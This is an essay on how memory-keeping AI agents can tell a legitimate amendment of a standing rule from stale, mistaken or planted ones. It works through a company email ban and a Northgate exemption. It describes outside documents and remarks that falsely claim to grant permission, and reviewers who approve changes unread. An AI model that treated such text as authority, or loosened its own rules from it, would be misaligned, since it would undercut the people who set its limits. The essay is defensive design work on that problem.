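Agents already have trouble replacing old information. *Supersede* (2026) found that models understand an update well when they read it, but often discard or fail to overwrite the relevant value when they have to decide what to keep in a limited memory. Neither larger models nor larger memories closed the gap. Training a small model to keep its memory current nearly doubled its accuracy on new cases, though many errors remained. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) similarly found that agents with a limited budget for checking often don't check whether a constraint inherited from earlier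 work still applies.

An outdated rule can be too permissive. In the cybersecurity tests by Cerruti and colleagues, the most common error was failing to save a legitimate change, which could leave an agent with a permission that someone had withdrawn. A memory that resists revision would make this worse, so even a company that cares only about safety needs rules it can change.

There is also a case for letting the agent help change the rules. People write rules in ordinary language and, as Hart argued, can't foresee every situation. *PolicyBank* (2026) studies agents that refine their understanding of a written policy from feedback, so that nobody has to edit the rules by hand. The agent sees the awkward cases first, for example if the ban delays a joint project every week, and may understand them better than the person who wrote the rule.

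One reason to make rules hard to change is that genuine changes are rare. Suppose the email ban has one genuine change in a year, while the agent encounters 200 remarks, notes and documents that could be mistaken for one. Even a gate that accepts 95% of genuine changes and only 2% of the others would, on average, let through about one genuine change and four false ones, so roughly 80% of the changes it accepted would be wrong.

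A mistake that loosens the ban is also harder to notice than one that tightens it. If the agent wrongly blocks an email, the colleague who wanted it sent will complain, but if it wrongly sends one, everyone involved is pleased and nobody notices the error. So an agent can adopt a stricter reading provisionally and ask whether it is right, but it should only propose a looser one. Even a stricter reading can do harm when delay is dangerous, as with the floor plan that the fire service needs.

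### Three tests of a legitimate change

The most obvious test is whether the change comes from someone entitled to make it. A program can apply this test if the platform records who sent each message. But the right person can be quoted out of context, or may only be thinking aloud. The false permissions that survived source filtering did cite people who could grant permission. The test is also too strict if it discards a record just because it mentions someone else too.

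Under explicit revocation, a change must name the rule it replaces and say what is different. This works well against shifts in meaning, because "Northgate is part of the team" doesn't mention the email ban and so can't amend it. It would also have stopped the purchasing record from widening the buyer's permission. But explicit revocation is weak on its own, because anyone can write a sentence in the right form.

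Requiring explicit wording can also be too demanding, because circumstances often change without anyone saying so. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 scenarios, covers memories that later events make invalid without anyone contradicting them. If Northgate's contract ends, an exemption for contracted partners should stop applying to Northgate even if nobody withdraws it. So it is sensible to require explicit wording to loosen a rule, but an exemption should lapse automatically when its conditions no longer hold.

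Approval is hardest to fake when it happens outside the text the agent reads. The compliance officer confirms the change on a settings page or with a signed record, and the program reads that confirmation directly. Nothing written in an email, a document or the agent's own notes can produce it. Provided the approval system is secure, this protects against text that imitates the operator, which pinning alone does not stop.

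This step depends on a person who examines the change, though. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "fictional human oversight" for review by people who lack the time, evidence or authority to judge independently. They suggest measuring how long reviews take and how often reviewers catch errors planted to test them. An officer who receives 40 requests a day will probably approve most of them unread, so the agent should save this step for changes that would loosen a rule.

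The tests cover each other's weaknesses, so a change that loosens a rule should pass all three. It should come from an entitled person, name the old rule, and have approval that the model can't write. A change that tightens a rule usually needs only a message from an entitled source.

### One amendment from start to finish

Suppose the compliance officer issues the email ban in January. The program saves it in a store that only the officer can change, pins its text in the agent's context, and sets up an outside check that blocks email to any address not on the staff list. It also saves a file of test requests with the correct verdict for each.

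In March, the office agent records that Northgate is a contractor and that its project lead attends meetings, along with the source of each fact. A colleague then writes that Northgate's people are part of the team. The agent stores this as something the colleague said, and the broader conclusion goes into probation. When the program replays the test requests with that conclusion added, the verdict on Northgate's project lead changes from "refuse" to "send". The conclusion therefore stays out of general memory, and the agent sends the officer a proposal that lists the affected cases.

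Before the officer replies, a document from Northgate states that the company now allows email to partners. The document comes from outside, so the agent can report its contents but can't use them as permission. The agent keeps refusing and tells its colleagues that a request is pending.

The officer decides that the project needs an exemption, but a narrower one than the agent proposed. On the settings page, the officer approves this text: "This replaces the January rule. Never email anyone outside the company, except project documents to staff of firms with a current partner contract." The program saves it as version two, keeps version one on file as superseded, and pins the new wording. It marks older notes that repeat the January ban as out of date so they don't crowd out the amendment in later searches. It also updates the test file. The project lead may now receive a delivery schedule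 but not payroll records, and a journalist still may not receive anything.

On Friday, a colleague asks the agent to send Northgate the revised schedule. The agent reads the pinned rule and prepares the email. Just before it goes out, the outside check tests whether the address belongs to Northgate, the file is in the project folder, and the contract is current. If any of these conditions fails, the check holds the email for a person to review.

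Northgate's contract ends in September, and nobody tells the agent. Its memory contains many successful emails to Northgate, and the pinned rule still allows email to partners. But the check looks up the contract again before sending, so the next schedule doesn't go out.

These steps combine parts that different researchers designed and tested separately, so the results for each part don't show how well they would work together. Somebody would also have to keep the staff list, the contract register and the test file accurate, because an error in any of them could block a legitimate email or release a forbidden one.
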